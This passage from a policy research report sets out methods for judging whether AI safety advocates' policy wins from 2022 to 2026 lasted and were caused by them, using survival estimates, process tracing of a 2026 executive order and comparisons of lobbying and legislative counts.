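Patashnik expects trouble for policies that spread their benefits thinly and impose large costs on a few groups, which would put AI safety laws in a weak position from the start. A frontier AI law slightly lowers everyone's risk of disaster, while a handful of rich companies pay for it. Voters can't see a disaster that the law prevented, so they are unlikely to defend it as they defend their pensions.

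Illinois's law, SB 315, may create more committed supporters. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Audit firms would then have a business to protect. Developers that have already hired compliance staff may also prefer to keep a rule that their competitors must follow. But writing a safety plan costs much less than buying aircraft, so developers could abandon it more easily.

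Agencies with budgets can also defend policies. The US AI Safety Institute survived the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI, though it has been renamed. New York's RAISE Act adds an oversight office, while California leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who has many other laws to enforce.

### Wins from 2023 to 2026

The list below includes policies that safety advocates broadly wanted, whether or not their advocacy caused them. Each policy's age is the time from its adoption to its end, or to December 5, 2026 if it is still in force.

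| Policy | Adopted | Age in months | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company promises to the White House | July 2023 | 40 | Voluntary, with no formal end |
| Biden's executive order | October 30, 2023 | 14.7 | Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 |
| British AI institute | November 2023 | 37 | Still operating, renamed |
| American AI institute | November 2023 | 37 | Still operating, renamed |
| Company promises at the Seoul summit | May 2024 | 30 | Voluntary, with no formal end |
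| EU rules for general-purpose models | August 2024 | 28 | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement powers in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | 14.2 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | 11 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | 4–5 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

Companies' promises are the hardest to track. In July 2023, seven companies told the White House that they would test models before release, among other things. The next year in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Neither set of promises is legally binding, and a company can stop keeping one without telling anybody, so researchers may not be able to tell when it ended.

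### Federal attempts to override state laws

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A single federal law on those subjects could therefore override all three.

After the Senate removed a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill in July 2025, the Trump administration tried to limit state laws without new legislation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these attempts. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, Trump told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission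 sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state law.

Pressure can change a law before a court rules on it. Colorado passed its act in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled and before the act took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original act, and legislators had already postponed it. The New York and Illinois laws, which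 have yet to take effect, could also be weakened before they do.

Congress could override state laws much more securely than the president can. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A safety group criticised the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the act would set national requirements for risk management, independent audits and incident reports. It would also stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

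The House had not voted on such a bill by mid-September. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. On November 19 Trahan published a new outline that called for "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override weaker ones. Somebody would have to decide which state laws are stronger, and that could be hard when a law is stricter on audits but looser on incident reports. Democrats take control of Congress in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this could bring a federal standard but will not end the differences between states.

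### A survival estimate

Researchers can't simply divide the number of surviving policies by the total, because some policies are too new to have faced much risk. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, takes account of this:

S(*t*) = ∏(1 − *d*/*n*)

S(*t*) is the estimated chance that a policy survives to age *t*. At each age at which any policy ended, *d* is the number that ended and *n* is the number still in force and under observation just before. The formula multiplies together the values of 1 − *d*/*n* for every such age up to *t*.

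A policy still in force counts toward *n* only up to its present age. Statisticians call such a policy "censored" because they know only that it has lasted at least that long. This avoids treating a five-month-old law as though it had survived for three years.

Leaving out the voluntary promises, the list has seven policies and one clear end, that of Biden's order at 14.7 months. The three state laws are all younger than that, so they do not count at that age. The other four policies do, including the order itself:

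S(15 months) = 1 − 1/4 = 75%

Six of the seven policies survive, but that simple share, 86%, makes the record look better than it is. No other policy has formally ended, so the survival estimate stays at 75% up to 37 months, the age of the oldest surviving policies. There are no data beyond that, although research on federal programmes suggests that such programmes remain vulnerable for about a decade.

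With only four policies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. SB 53 is about two weeks short of being included. If it survives past December 21, 2026, the sample will grow to five policies and the estimate will rise to 80%, even though no policy's status will have changed.

Small changes in the definitions matter just as much. Treating both sets of company promises as still in effect would raise the estimate to 83%. Counting each institute's change of name as the end of one policy and the start of another would reduce the 37-month estimate for the original seven to 25%. Both choices are defensible, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the movement's wins usually last.

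This list also does not meet the method's assumptions. According to *Kaplan-Meier Estimator*, researchers usually assume that cases are independent and that cases entering a study early have similar prospects to those entering late. A single act of Congress could end all three state laws on the same day, so they are not independent. The policy that ended was an executive order, while the newest policies are statutes, so how long the order lasted reveals little about how long the statutes will last. A larger study could compare state AI laws with one another, but the age of the oldest laws would still limit how far ahead it could estimate survival.

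### Policies that survive on paper

Patashnik uses "smothering" to describe reforms that remain law while newer policies destroy their purpose. The Affordable Care Act has survived but lost major provisions. Congress reduced the penalty for having no insurance to zero, and repealed a tax on expensive health plans and a board intended to control costs. Ragusa points out that Congress can also cut a programme's funding without changing the law that created it.

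SB 53 is still law, but Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that it did not cover its first big test, OpenAI's hacking incident, and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, thought the narrower scope was a mistake. California's attorney general has investigated the Hugging Face attack anyway, and announced a subpoena to OpenAI in September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The subpoena is evidence that the state is willing to investigate a developer, but weak evidence that SB 53 is working, since California has other laws that could support an investigation.

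SB 53 lost some of its content, including its audit requirement, before it was signed. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments also limited which employees could use the bill's whistleblower protections. A study that tracks the law only from signature would miss these changes. Starting from the original bill would capture a substantial loss, but would mix the politics of passing a law with the politics of keeping it.

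Enforcement has to be measured separately. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so an absence of fines before then is uninformative. After that, few fines could mean that companies comply, that officials are reluctant to act or that the rules require little. Researchers would have to check what companies do, for instance by comparing their published safety plans with their releases. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

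For each policy, researchers should record whether it is still legally valid, how many of its original duties remain, and whether anybody checks compliance. A single end date would hide cases where a policy has lapsed by some of these measures but not others.

### When survival is poor evidence of influence

A policy may last because it requires little change. SB 53, for example, mostly requires what the largest developers already did, so companies have less reason to fight it than to fight a law that could stop them from releasing a model.

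On the scale of AI regulation used earlier, existing law stood at 10 and licensing at 100. Suppose one law reaches 40 and lasts two years, while another reaches 15 and lasts ten. Multiplying each law's gain over existing law by the years it lasts gives 60 for the first and 50 for the second. Ranking the laws only by how long they last would reverse the order. The calculation is crude, because nobody knows whether a point of regulation is worth the same everywhere on the scale.

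Governments may also repeal a policy for reasons that have little to do with its advocates. On his first day in office, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda at once, on subjects from climate to immigration. The AI order was one of them, though Republicans had also targeted it specifically, promising in their 2024 platform to repeal it. The platform objected both to limits on innovation and to what it saw as left-wing ideas in the order. The order covered civil rights, workers and privacy as well as catastrophic risk, so its revocation does not show which part Republicans disliked most. Researchers could compare the order with Biden's other technology orders, including those that Trump kept.

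Advocates can gain when a law they supported ends. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits, and overrode California's SB 53, which does not, a survival study would count SB 53 as having ended even though developers in California faced stricter audit rules. Whether advocates had gained overall would depend on what else the federal law removed and how well the government enforced it.

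A policy's survival is more informative when the policy has withstood a serious attack. SB 53 has outlasted a year of federal attempts to limit state laws, but those attempts were not aimed only at frontier AI rules, and Congress passes few bills of any kind. Trahan's move from a three-year override in June to floor preemption in November is a more specific case, and researchers could ask her staff what caused it. If her staff cited the safety group's objections to the June draft, that would be decent evidence that advocates helped protect the state laws. The evidence would be much weaker if they cited the midterm results or state governments instead.

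## Separating advocates' influence from other causes

A policy can match what AI safety advocates wanted, and last for years, even if they had no influence on it. Researchers can use process tracing to test whether advocates influenced a decision. They list rival explanations for the decision, work out what evidence each should have left, and look for that evidence. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 is a good case for this method because the press obtained an earlier draft and several people involved talked to reporters.

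### Four kinds of test

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts tests by whether an explanation has to pass them to survive, and whether passing is enough to confirm it. Suppose a researcher suspects that a safety group supplied a clause in a bill:

| Test | Example | If the evidence turns up | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The group had campaigned on the subject | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely |
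| Hoop | The group had the idea before the drafters wrote the clause | Still possible | Ruled out |
| Smoking gun | A drafter's email says "use their wording" | Confirmed | Somewhat less likely |
| Doubly decisive | A complete set of dated drafts and messages traces the clause to the group | Confirmed, and rivals ruled out | Ruled out |

Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly, because what a piece of evidence proves depends on what the researcher already knows. In a 2019 addendum, he also credits Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations do not always exclude one another. Two causes may have worked together, so evidence for one does not necessarily count against the other.

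Bayes' rule expresses the same reasoning in numbers. For an explanation H and a piece of evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × (1 − P(H))]

P(H) is the researcher's confidence in the explanation before seeing the evidence, and P(H | E) is the confidence afterwards. P(E | H) is the chance of finding the evidence if the explanation is true, and P(E | not H) is the chance of finding it if the explanation is false.

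Take the claim that the drafters of the June order got its review of frontier models from safety groups' proposals. The order judges models only on their "advanced cyber capabilities", whereas safety groups usually also want tests for biological weapons and loss of control. Suppose a researcher starts out 40% confident in the claim. She thinks a review limited to hacking had a 20% chance of emerging if the drafters used the groups' proposals and a 60% chance if they did not:

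P(H | E) = (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.08 / 0.44 ≈ 18%

Her confidence falls by more than half. All three inputs are judgements, and someone who started at 60% would end at 33%. But writing the inputs down lets critics see exactly where they disagree. A hoop test looks for evidence that is almost certain to exist if the explanation is true. A smoking gun is evidence that would hardly ever exist if the explanation were false.

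Researchers can repeat the calculation for each new piece of evidence if they allow for its overlap with earlier evidence. If three news reports about the order relied on the same official, treating them as independent would count that official's account three times.

### From Mythos to the signed order

- April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos, a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, and restricts it to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, call an urgent meeting with financial executives, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.
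- Early May: The *New York Times* reports that the White House is considering an order to vet new models. Axios adds that officials have already briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.
- May 20: Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) describes a draft.
- May 21: The White House calls off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already in the air, as Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, recount.
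- June 1: Trump approves a revised order after a meeting of senior aides.
- June 2: Trump signs it in private.

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* published the whole May draft, so anyone can compare it with the White House text of the signed order. Both set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government early access to their most capable models, for up to 90 days in the draft and up to 30 in the signed order. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* describes the signed order's limit as 30 days before public release. The order counts the 30 days back from release to "other trusted partners", which may come well before public release.

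The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found only one other notable change, which routes the standards agency's advice through the commerce secretary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the shorter window the only substantive difference.

The comparison also helps date one disputed concession. A source told Axios that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had pushed for the clause that rules out mandatory licensing (Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*). That clause was already in the May draft. If the two men won it, they did so before the cancelled signing, not in exchange for reviving the order.

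Second-hand descriptions of drafts can lead researchers to see concessions that were never made. On May 20 Axios wrote that companies would share models "at least" 90 days before public release, while the leaked text says "up to" 90. A researcher who relied on Axios's description would conclude that someone had changed the minimum to a maximum before June.

### Who shortened the review

According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks attended briefings on the order in the week of the planned signing and reportedly said he would not oppose it. He then phoned Trump to warn that voluntary vetting could become licensing in practice, and that a later administration might make the vetting compulsory.

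The claim that Sacks got the review shortened passes a hoop test, because he had access to Trump before the text changed. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that he joined the June 1 meeting by phone and that aides wrote the final language the next morning. The evidence that comes closest to a smoking gun is one unnamed source, who told Axios that Sacks had secured the 30-day window. That source may be an ally who wanted Sacks to get the credit, so the evidence is decent but not conclusive.

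Companies had also asked for a shorter window, and some wanted only 14 days. WIRED reports that Trump agreed once he felt enough of the industry accepted 30 days. CSIS thinks the 30-day window was probably a compromise between officials worried about security and officials sympathetic to industry. These accounts are compatible with Sacks's involvement, since he was passing on objections that companies were also making.

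The change cut the window from the draft's 90 days to 30, which is 79% of the way to the 14 days that some companies wanted. But Trump still signed the order, after a delay of only 12 days. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, said that Sacks may have "won the battle" over timing but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document.

The evidence that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg stopped the signing is weaker than the first reports suggested. Semafor reported that they and Sacks had persuaded the White House to halt the order. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* in The Standard includes their denials: Musk said that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. If they are right, the claim that the two men stopped the signing fails a hoop test. White House call logs could confirm the timing. Gizmodo also cites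 a Politico report that the signing was halted because the top chief executives could not come to the ceremony.

### Four explanations for the order

The shorter window is a smaller puzzle than why an administration hostile to AI regulation issued the order at all. Four explanations are plausible:

| Explanation | Hoop test | Smoking gun |
|---|---|---|
| Capability shock | Work on the order began after officials learned of Mythos | A dated memo that starts the work and gives Mythos as the reason |
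| Advocates' earlier work | Their proposals or testers existed first, and the drafters knew of them | A drafter who says the review came from a safety group |
| Company interests | Influential companies preferred the order to what they expected otherwise | A company's requested wording in the next draft |
| Election pressure | Advisers discussed voters before Trump approved the order | A memo recommending the order as a way to win votes |

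Mythos best explains the timing. The administration had spent its first year dismantling Biden's AI safety policies, but within weeks of the Mythos announcement it was planning a review of its own. The order's content also fits this explanation, since nearly all of it is about hacking. However, a source told Axios that before Mythos appeared, officials had been working on a plan for the Pentagon to test AI systems (Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*), which suggests that some officials were already worried. Mythos could still have caused the wider review, because the earlier plan covered systems that federal, state and local governments would use.

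Anthropic also partly caused the shock by choosing to withhold Mythos and publicise the danger. Another developer might have released a similar model quietly. If Anthropic counts as a safety advocate, the two explanations overlap.

The explanation that credits advocates' earlier work depends on what was already available in April. Axios notes that many of the ideas under discussion had appeared in Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had revoked. Davis Wright Tremaine traces the government's testing programme, now at CAISI, to the Biden years. Safety advocates had asked for such testing and helped develop it, so this explanation passes half of its hoop test.

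Other people had prepared similar options, though. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that the review resembled a "kick the tires" period that Frazier, a law academic, had proposed with the former White House adviser Dean Ball. Davis Wright Tremaine compares another part of the order, a clearinghouse for software flaws, to Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos with selected companies. The accounts by WIRED, Kahn and Axios describe officials, companies and Sacks arguing over the text, and none mentions a safety group taking part.

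Opponents attributed the order to advocates. A source told Axios that it was "just something doomers wanted", and Sacks said on his podcast that "AI ideologues or doomers" were using Mythos to build a permanent bureaucracy. Both remarks came from people who wanted to discredit government review, so they are weak evidence that advocates influenced the order.

Company interests explain the order's limits better than its existence. The order is voluntary and disclaims licensing, although Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had suggested in May that AI models might need approval as drugs do. But Anthropic and OpenAI supported voluntary vetting, and people at the leading developers told Axios that cooperating could help them avoid harsher measures. WIRED reported that executives at several large firms also told the administration it could not put off an order forever. These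 companies may have seen the order as protection against harsher measures, while companies that feared any review would probably have preferred no order.

The evidence for election pressure is the weakest. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) names the midterms and Mythos as the two factors behind the change of approach, and more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including Steve Bannon, had signed a letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. But Trump signed the order privately, and a president seeking votes would probably have signed it in front of cameras. The order also gives the government no power to block dangerous models, although 87% of Republican voters favoured such a power in a poll published on May 22 by the Future of Life Institute, a safety group. That was the day after the cancelled signing, so the poll could have helped revive the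 order but could not have prompted it.

A list of explanations can also be incomplete. WIRED reports that Bessent wanted to discuss a shared framework with China, and that those talks had to wait until the administration settled its domestic policy. That gave him a diplomatic reason to want an order, regardless of what advocates, companies or voters thought.

Mythos probably explains why the White House acted when it did, and objections from companies and Sacks explain why it did so little. Advocates may have contributed by making a review an available option, much as Kingdon's theory would predict. It is unclear even whether they made the policy stronger or weaker. Without an existing programme of voluntary tests, the White House might have done nothing, or it might have adopted Hassett's licensing idea, which many advocates would have preferred. Interviewers should therefore ask the drafters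 what they would have written if no testing programme had existed.

### The order's preference attainment score

A group's spatial score is its distance from the reversion point, the policy that would otherwise apply, minus its distance from the outcome. Suppose safety advocates wanted 90 days of government access, the longest window in either text. Some companies wanted 14 days, and a third group, invented for this example, wanted no review. The outcome is 30 days.

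| Assumed ideal | Score if the alternative was no order (0 days) | Score if the alternative was the May draft (90 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates: 90 days | +30 | −60 |
| Companies: 14 days | −2 | +60 |
| Opponents of any review: 0 days | −30 | +60 |

The result is a modest success for advocates compared with no order, which was probably the alternative after May 21, but a heavy defeat compared with the draft that seemed about to become policy on May 20. The first column also assumes that developers gave the government no early access before June. CSIS notes that most major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test models before release, and doubts that the order will change much in practice. If they were already giving the government 30 days of early access, the advocates' score would be zero.

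Counting days also leaves out whether review is mandatory, which many advocates care about more than the number of days. Any who wanted mandatory review did not get it. Giving the whole order a single score would require deciding how many days of voluntary review equal one day of mandatory review, and there is no obvious way to decide that.

Even if researchers agreed on a score, it could not identify the cause. All four explanations concern the same 30-day order, so the score would be +30 under each. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely whether or not an explanation is true leaves confidence in it unchanged. Researchers need evidence that is more likely under some explanations than others, such as when work on the order began or who first suggested 30 days.

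The estimate of advocates' influence also depends on when researchers measure the outcome. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the still unpublished testing framework a "de facto" licensing system, close to what Sacks had feared. In September, six companies signed a voluntary White House plan that includes independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They are due to hire outside auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A score based on the June text would miss both developments, but a score that included the audits would also reflect new causes, including that summer's attack on Hugging Face.

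### Did FTX and the OpenAI crisis cost influence?

Comparing AI safety advocates' successes before and after FTX's failure and the OpenAI crisis cannot show whether either event reduced their influence. ChatGPT was released the month FTX failed, and it increased demand for AI expertise, so advocates could have gained access overall even if the FTX scandal lost them some.

One solution is to compare groups that had effective altruist ties with similar AI policy groups that did not:

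effect of the scandal ≈ change for groups with ties − change for groups without ties

Suppose invitations to testify rose from 10 a year to 16 for the groups with ties, and from 10 to 22 for the others. The estimated effect is 6 − 12 = −6. By this estimate, the groups with ties received six fewer invitations a year than they would have without the scandal, even though their access grew. Researchers should classify groups by their ties before November 2022, since some may have dropped the label afterwards.

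FTX's failure also cut off grants, so this comparison would mix the effects of losing money and losing reputation. To separate them, researchers could compare effective altruist groups that FTX had funded with those it had not, since both got bad publicity but only the first lost grants. ChatGPT may also have helped the groups with ties more than the others, because they had more specialists in advanced AI. To check for this, researchers could repeat the comparison in pandemic prevention, which effective altruists also fund and where ChatGPT mattered much less.

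AI safety advocacy may keep its influence even when particular groups lose theirs. If a senator replaces a witness from an effective altruist group with a professor who gives the same warning, the group loses access but the senator still hears the argument. Researchers should therefore record both who makes the argument and how often officials hear it.

Comparing countries could help if the stigma was weaker in some of them. Researchers would first have to measure it, for instance by the share of news articles about AI safety that mention FTX or effective altruism. They could then check whether advocates lost more influence where that share was higher. The United States and Britain did not obviously differ in 2023, when both governments announced AI safety institutes. They diverged in 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI while Britain's Labour government kept Ian Hogarth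 and promoted Jade Leung, but the change of president explains this at least as well as stigma does. Canada would be a useful third case, since it announced an AI safety institute in 2024.

The timing of losses is easier to study. Losses caused by the scandals should have begun soon after FTX failed in November 2022 or after the OpenAI crisis in November 2023, while losses caused by the 2024 election should have begun in early 2025. Most of the evidence fits the election. Biden's order and the British summit came after FTX failed. After the OpenAI crisis, the Commerce Department appointed Paul Christiano, and the Senate heard testimony from Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed Altman. She may even have been invited because of her part in the crisis.

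Some losses did come earlier. Politico reported in 2024 that industry had gained the upper hand in Congress, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. Industry lobbying can explain both. The report that NIST staff had threatened to resign over Christiano's links to effective altruism is more direct evidence of stigma, although he got the job.

A bad reputation can also do little harm until an opponent uses it. The White House began attacking effective altruism by name long after FTX failed, and the association with fraud may have made those attacks more effective. If so, the scandals and the election both contributed to the losses, and a test that attributes the losses to whichever came just before them would miss the scandals' share. The attacks on the June order do not settle whether the association mattered, because they used the word "doomer", which mocks a belief about AI and does not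 refer to FTX. Researchers could look for dated messages in which officials cited effective altruist ties as their reason for refusing a meeting or rejecting a candidate.

Published work on the movement contains material for these comparisons but not the comparisons themselves. Politico's articles and the Washington Examiner's count of fellows have no comparison group without effective altruist ties, and Leach's study of Senate hearings begins after FTX failed, so it has no earlier period to compare. It is unclear whether anyone has compared groups or countries. Public records allow at least a rough timing comparison, but it is the weakest of the three because so much else changed on the same dates.

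An experiment would avoid many of these problems. Researchers could send congressional staff the same AI proposal and tell a randomly chosen half that its authors received effective altruist funding. With 400 replies, split evenly between the two groups, and support near 50%, the margin of error for the difference would be about ten percentage points. The experiment could therefore detect a severe stigma but not a mild one. It would measure the stigma at the time of the survey, so it could not show how much influence advocates had lost in 2023.

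## Comparing the indicators across 2022 to 2026

Researchers have to compare numbers from different years to judge whether AI safety advocates gained or lost influence between 2022 and 2026. The comparison works only if the numbers measure the same thing, follow the same counting rule, and are expressed as shares of a suitable total. Few of the published series on AI policy meet all three conditions.

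Suppose, in an invented case, that officials mention catastrophic risk twice as often as they did a few years earlier, while their statements about AI in general quadruple:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of catastrophic risk | 100 | 200 |
| All statements about AI | 500 | 2,000 |
| Share that mention catastrophic risk | 20% | 10% |

Mentions of catastrophe doubled, but their share of all statements about AI halved. The share is usually the better guide to advocates' influence, because mentions may have risen only because a new product got people talking more about AI in general. But the share can also fall without anyone becoming less worried about catastrophe, for example if politicians start making speeches about data centres and electricity prices.

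### Counting by one rule

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, scanned 82,967 federal bills from the 114th Congress, which began in January 2015, to the 119th. They found 558 with titles about AI (0.7%), of which only 14 (2.5%) became law. The 119th Congress has a month left, so more could still pass. A search of titles also misses AI clauses inside larger laws such as the annual defence bill.

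The title search gives a single total for six Congresses, which shows no trend, and filling in the years from other counts would mix different counting rules. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives 173 pieces of legislation for 2019 and 2020, including any that merely contained language about AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives 171 proposed bills for 2023 and 221 for 2024. Those four years add up to 565, more than the title search found in almost twelve years. Anyone who used the title search for the early years and a broader count for the later ones would report a surge that came partly from changing the rule.

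Publishers also change their counting methods between editions. The 2025 edition of the Stanford report credited the United States with 27 national AI laws from 2016 to 2024. The next edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), gives 25 for 2016 to 2025 and notes that its method has changed. The total fell by two even though Congress passed the Take It Down Act on intimate images in 2025, so subtracting one total from the other does not give the number of AI laws passed that year.

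Sometimes a change in what is counted appears only in a footnote. The Congressional Research Service's *House Full Committee Hearings* (2025) lists 19 hearings for the House Ways and Means Committee in 2013–14, 70 in 2015–16 and 12 in 2017–18. The 2015–16 figure is higher mainly because the committee included its subcommittees' hearings in it.

Combining lobbying counts from different sources can greatly exaggerate growth. *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall, 2024) reported that 158 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in 2022. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, found just over 300 for the same year and more than 1,000 for 2025, using a search that included data centres and autonomous vehicles. By Public Citizen's count, the number of organisations more than tripled in three years, but comparing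 Henshall's 2022 figure with Public Citizen's 2025 figure would suggest that it grew more than sixfold.

Even under a single rule, the measured growth in AI lobbying depends on what is counted. Tanglis and O'Grady found that the number of people lobbying on AI rose by 168% from 2022 to 2025. The number of lobbyist-client pairings rose faster, by 265%, from 1,672 to 6,110, because many lobbyists took on more clients. Pairings are a better measure of activity, but the number of people is easier to compare with the total number of lobbyists.

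MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 99 new state AI laws in 2024 and 144 in 2025, an increase of 45%. Stanford HAI, which includes only laws containing the phrase "artificial intelligence", counts 131 and 150, an increase of 15%. MultiState also counts the bills introduced, which rose from 634 to 1,208, so the share that became law fell from about 16% to 12%.

These yearly totals can serve as denominators for counts of safety advocates' activity:

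| Count | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress | 18 | 131 | – | 102 |
| AI bills proposed in Congress | about 80 | 171 | 221 | – |
| AI laws passed by states | – | 49 | 131 | 150 |
| Federal AI regulations | – | 25 | 59 | 58 |
| Federal lobbyists working on AI | 1,332 | 2,210 | 3,101 | 3,570 |
| Their share of all federal lobbyists | 11% | 17% | 24% | 26% |

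The lobbying figures come from Tanglis and O'Grady, and the rest come from Stanford HAI. A dash means the sources give no exact figure. The number of bills in 2022 is an estimate based on Stanford HAI's remark that proposals had almost tripled by 2024.

### ChatGPT and the choice of a starting year

ChatGPT appeared so late in 2022 that the year is effectively the last before the boom. The number of AI lobbyists had been flat since 2020, then rose by 66% in 2023. The number of witnesses at AI hearings rose more than sevenfold the same year. In 2025 it was more than five times its 2022 level but 22% below its 2023 level. Either starting year is defensible, so a study should give both results.

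ChatGPT also changed who lobbies on AI. The head of one lobbying firm told Bloomberg Government that "there is no such thing as an AI client" because AI now affects every industry. Software and services companies accounted for less than a third of corporate AI lobbying in 2025, according to Tanglis and O'Grady. An AI lobbyist that year might have been lobbying on medical devices or bank loans, so a safety group's share of all AI lobbying could fall even if safety rules gained no new opponents.

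Transcripts of hearings are incomplete at both ends of the period. Hiray, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CoCoHD*, could not get 2021 and 2022 transcripts for the House Energy and Commerce Committee because video took priority during the pandemic. According to *C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset of questions asked at hearings, transcripts appear two months to two years after a hearing. A word search could therefore show warnings about AI rising after 2022 and falling in 2026 only because some 2022 and 2026 transcripts are missing. Researchers could avoid this by transcribing the videos themselves.

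Hearing counts also leave out other meetings. The Congressional Research Service excludes roundtables, so its totals would miss the House's AI roundtable of April 2026.

### A new president and new majorities

There were 59 federal AI regulations in 2024 and 58 in 2025, but their direction changed. Stanford HAI's count for 2025 includes Trump's order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, which replaced Biden's safety order. The count is a fair measure of how active the government was, but not of whether its actions were what safety advocates wanted.

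Control of Congress affects hearings too. Leach studied Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, when Democrats chose the chairs. Extending her series to 2025 would also measure the preferences of Republican chairs. The Environmental and Energy Study Institute's *On the Hill in 2025*, a review of climate and energy hearings, gives the same warning about its yearly counts. Comparing similar years helps. Both 2023 and 2025 were the first year of a Congress with a Republican House, and 2022 and 2026 were midterm election years. The Democratic takeover in January will create another break.

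Some state legislatures normally meet only every other year, which complicates comparisons between consecutive years. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that 29 states had passed AI laws by the middle of the year, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025, and suggests that federal efforts to override state laws may have contributed. But Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota all passed AI laws in 2025, and their legislatures normally meet only in odd-numbered years, which could explain up to four states of the ten-state drop. Comparing 2026 with 2024 would remove this problem.

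### New organisations and stronger models

Some of the most visible groups, including Leading the Future, did not exist in 2022. AI super PACs spent nothing that year and heavily on the 2026 elections, so researchers cannot calculate a growth rate. The 2022 figure of zero is also misleading, because Sam Bankman-Fried was a large political donor that year and a list of AI committees would omit his donations. Researchers would get a fairer comparison by tracking the donors to both sides, whatever their committees were called.

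The same policy can become stricter as AI models advance. SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations dates from February 2024. Le and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models doubles every five to ten months. At that rate, it would grow between 8 and 64 times in the 30 months to August 2026. A bill introduced then with the same threshold would cover models much further below the frontier, so it would be a mistake to score the two bills as equally strict.

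What counts as a moderate policy has also changed. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (June 2024) reported that Congress had not fast-tracked any of the proposals to control advanced AI. Representative Ted Lieu said that he and his colleagues were still gathering data on dangers such as AI-designed biological weapons. Two years later, after Anthropic had announced Mythos, an administration hostile to regulation set up voluntary government reviews of new models. By late 2026, a senator who supported voluntary testing was endorsing current policy, whereas the same position in 2023 had been a request for something new.

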